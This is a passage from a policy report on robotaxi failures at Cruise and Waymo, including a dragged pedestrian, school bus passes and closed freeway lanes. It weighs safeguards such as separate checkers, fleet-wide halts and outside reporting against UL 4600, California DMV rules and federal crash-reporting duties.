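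Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety supervisors too early, and that a supervisor could have prevented the dragging. A person in the car feels a bump whether or not the software detects it. But putting a supervisor in every car removes much of the economic reason for a robotaxi. Supervisors also do not prevent every collision, since the Tesla that hit a chain in Austin had a safety monitor aboard.

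### Human confirmation in named situations

A company can list situations in which a car must get a person's approval before it proceeds, regardless of the software's confidence level. Approaching a stopped school bus is an obvious candidate.

Operators can reasonably object that such rules overload remote staff, as happened when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark. Covering school buses would probably take much less staff time. Waymo's cars meet thousands of stopped school buses a week. If the number is 5,000 and each takes an agent 30 seconds, the work comes to about 42 hours a week. Even if all of it falls within 30 hours of school runs, it would occupy 1.4 agents on average, out of roughly 70 on duty. The peaks would be higher, because many buses load at about the same time, but they would not resemble the surge during a power cut, when hundreds of cars in one city request help at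 once.

A person asked to confirm what the car sees can still give the wrong answer, as happened in Austin in January 2026. Requiring the car's own sensor readings to match that answer before the car moves would usually delay it no longer than the rest of the bus's stop.

A more serious weakness is that the car has to recognize the listed situation. Some of the cars in the Austin videos reportedly never slowed down, so a rule about stopped school buses might not have triggered. The school district could supply the trigger by sharing the live positions of its buses, but it would have to keep that data accurate and secure.

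### Separate sensors and separately built checkers

The Cruise car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidars. A downward-facing camera, a short-range radar or a pressure-sensitive strip could cover some of the hidden area and keep the car from moving while something is there.

A new sensor alone might not have helped in that crash, because a camera already had the woman's legs in view. There, and in the events behind the pole, flood and school bus recalls, the car needed a separate rule that could stop it. A checker might block the car from driving into any solid object, whatever damage score the main software has assigned, or keep it from passing a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the planner predicts about traffic behind.

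A separately built checker adds hardware, maintenance and false alarms. Dirt, snow or a plastic bag under the car could set off a false alarm and keep the car stopped in traffic. A checker that acts only when a car is about to move after a collision has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm than one that runs throughout the trip, so sensing under the car at that point seems one of the more practical versions.

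A separately built checker can still share the main software's mistakes, especially if it uses the same map or cameras. A simple distance measurement is less likely to share the mistakes of a neural network that labels objects, but it can't show when a bus is loading children.

### Keeping cars out of difficult conditions

An operator can use forecasts, calendars and maps to keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. The dispatch system enforces the limit, so the car doesn't have to recognize the hazard. The operator can also impose limits quickly, as Waymo showed with its same-day restrictions after the flood.

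The drawback of taking cars off the road is lost service. Austin ISD's request, which Waymo refused, would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for eight hours and ten minutes of each school day, including both rush hours. Keeping cars off particular streets only while buses are loading there would reduce service less, but it would depend on accurate bus routes and times.

These limits cover only hazards that somebody can anticipate. A burst pipe can flood a street in dry weather, and a road crew can close a lane without notice. A company also has to know what its cars handle badly, and it may learn that only from an incident.

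### Halting a behaviour across the fleet

Fleet-wide monitoring checks the combined data from many cars for errors. If it finds a dangerous behaviour, the operator stops every car from repeating it, for instance by barring the fleet from freeways. To catch silent failures, people or newer software have to review recordings of selected scenes, such as all those in which a car should have met a school bus according to the district's schedule.

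The dates in Waymo's recall filings suggest that an early halt could prevent many repeat failures. The first of the 13 known entries into closed freeway lanes happened on 11 April 2026, eight days before the next five. If Waymo had halted freeway driving after that event until it had a working fix, it would have prevented the other 12. Similarly, all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the school bus defect came after the first known event on 22 September 2025. These are best cases, because Waymo identified the September event as the first only in hindsight.

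An operator also has to decide when to lift a halt. Waymo made lifting its first freeway restriction conditional on operational measures, which did not prevent the Bay Area events. For the second, the condition was finding and addressing the root causes. The second condition is safer after a silent failure, because a company that doesn't know the cause can't tell whether its measures address it. But Waymo took 37 days after the second restriction to resume some freeway driving.

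Koopman thinks Cruise should have stood its fleet down. Kyle Vogt defended keeping it on the road by pointing to the company's overall safety record, and operators may similarly object that a single event is too rare to justify a stand-down. Koopman has the better argument, at least for severe harm, because all of Cruise's cars shared the defect. For a scrape against a chain, it would make more sense to halt only that manoeuvre or to block the entrance on the map.

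Some failures repeat too quickly for a committee to intervene, as in the second collision with the towed pickup. An automatic warning to nearby cars might have prevented that collision, but the area to avoid would have had to move with the pickup.

### Reports from police, schools and the public

A direct channel to the company lets outsiders report errors that neither the car nor the fleet monitoring has found. If the caller reaches an operator with the power to stop the car, the operator can do so immediately. More often, the report arrives after the event and can only help prevent the next one.

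Schools are a particularly good source of reports because many of their buses carry cameras. Austin's cases began in August 2025, but the district didn't send Waymo its list until November. If the district had checked its footage and sent each clip promptly, Waymo could have looked for a pattern sooner.

The company needs staff to answer and sort the reports. Because some will be mistaken or malicious, probably only emergency officials should be able to stop a car, while reports from the public should go to a reviewer. Reporting fails if nobody is watching the car, or if nobody answers promptly, as happened to city dispatchers during the San Francisco power cut.

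### The safeguards against the cases

In the table, "prevented" means the safeguard would probably have prevented the harm or the illegal pass. "Limited" means it could only have limited repetition, and "none" means it would have made no difference. The two entries marked "recorded" are based on what happened. The others are inferences that assume the safeguard works as designed and people answer correctly. "Confirmation" refers to named traffic situations and excludes crashes.

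| Case | Stay still after contact | Confirmation | Separate sensor or checker | Operating limits | Fleet-wide halt | Outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise pullover, 2023 | Prevented | None | Prevented | None | Limited | None (recorded) |
| School bus defect, 2025 | None | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | None | None (recorded) | Prevented | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
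| Chains and gates | None | Prevented at listed entrances | Prevented at low speed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Utility pole, 2024 | None | None | Prevented | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | None | None | Prevented | None | Limited | None |
| Flood water, 2026 | None | Prevented if the car stopped short | Prevented | Prevented if forecast | Limited | Limited |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | None | None | Prevented in the Bay Area | Prevented for planned closures | Limited | Limited |

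The separate checker looks strongest largely because, once an error is known, it is easy to describe a checker that would have caught it. Before the crash in the Phoenix alley, somebody would have had to suspect that the main software could undervalue a pole. A fleet-wide halt does not prevent the first failure, but in every case it could limit repeats without anyone having predicted the cause.

The entries for the school bus defect cover only cars that yielded to the bus and then drove on. A confirmation rule triggered by the car's own software would have made no difference if the car never recognized the bus.

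### What UL 4600 covers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. This definition comes from UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), which announced the third edition of UL 4600, the best-known safety-case standard for vehicles without human supervision. The American National Standards Institute's online store lists that edition, dated 17 March 2023, as the most recent.

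UL's standard *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that the vehicle drives "without human supervision and without expectation of human intervention" in normal operation. A company therefore can't base its safety case on a remote agent happening to spot an error. In principle, the safety case has to cover errors the car doesn't detect, because they affect its safety.

In practice, the argument covers only the hazards its writers thought of. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its lists of prompts. A team could follow the standard and still overlook a pickup being towed at an angle.

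*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) discusses UL 4600 alongside older standards, which it describes as insufficient on their own for highly automated vehicles. Of these older standards, ISO 26262 covers hardware and software failures, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies like those in the Cruise crash. Most of the failures in this report are closer to functional insufficiencies.

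### California's rules

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). The rules don't apply in Texas, Arizona or Georgia, where most of the Waymo cases happened.

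California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to describe its safety case. The description must address the "safety of the intended function", which should include silent failures in which nothing has broken. But the state does not require companies to follow the UL 4600 safety standard. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that no single overarching standard exists and that it wants companies to explain which methods they used. Companies describe how their evidence supports their safety argument but don't have to submit all of the evidence.

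Companies objected that this duty is broader than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The DMV rejected the objection, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Several other provisions depend on the car detecting a problem. Each driverless car needs a communication link that lets it "seek and receive" remote support, but the rules do not list situations in which it must request it. The company must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and functionality, but this monitoring would reveal a failed sensor more readily than a misinterpreted school bus.

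The regular reports have a similar gap. Operators must report when driverless cars become immobilized, but the state has no count of cars that keep driving when they should stop, unless they crash or a police officer reports them. The DMV also replaced its old reports on disengagements, in which a test driver switched off the automation for any reason, with reports on system failures. It defines a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV points out that the old reports included many harmless precautions, but they could also include cases where a driver took over because a system that had not malfunctioned misread the scene, and those may no longer count.

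The provisions that rely on other people are better at covering errors the car does not detect. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who observes a traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. It is unclear whether an officer who watches footage from a bus camera has "observed" the violation. The DMV can also demand information after a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform, so a bystander's video could be enough.

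Companies must certify that trained staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and can immobilize a car or move it as directed. Within two minutes of an official's message, they must also order their fleets to leave or avoid an area, but schools have no equivalent channel.

The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, hours, roads or weather, require a person in each car, and act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To remove a restriction listed on its permit, a company generally needs a new approval and at least 25,000 further test miles. The DMV can use these powers to limit or halt an entire fleet, but someone has to discover the error first.

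The deployment rules do not require a car to stay still after contact. The company must describe how a car whose driving system has failed can stop safely, including by moving clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". That wording allows a car to wait where it is but does not make waiting the first step. The required data recorder must store at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This requirement does not cover Cruise's pullover, which began after the collision, or a car that passes a bus without hitting anything.

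### Federal reporting duties

The current version of the federal crash-reporting order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged for now in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May 2026.

A company has five days to report a robotaxi crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed or involves a pedestrian or anyone else outside a car. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. The $1,000 damage threshold applies mainly when another vehicle hits the robotaxi. If the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself, its company must report any property damage. Companies must therefore report most collisions with chains, gates and poles, even those at walking pace.

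The order covers errors the car did not detect, because the duty begins when the company receives notice from any source, including a news report or a complaint. But it applies only when there is a physical impact, which excludes most of the school bus passes and any drive through closed lanes without hitting anything.

NHTSA declined to add near-misses to its reporting order because of the extra work for companies. That is a fair concern for near-misses in general, since companies could disagree about what counts, but it is weaker for a narrow duty to report known passes of stopped school buses. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. At that rate, 100 bus reports a year would take 200 hours, about 1% of the 19,208 hours it expects the whole order to require, though searching for unknown passes would take longer.

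Manufacturers must separately report safety defects, even if no crash has occurred. Waymo filed its school bus recall under this duty, though it had reported no related collision. The duty can cover a silent failure, but only after the company finds the error and determines that it is a safety defect. NHTSA plans to make its crash-reporting order a permanent regulation. If it publishes a proposal, the public may have another chance to argue for reports on errors that don't cause a collision.
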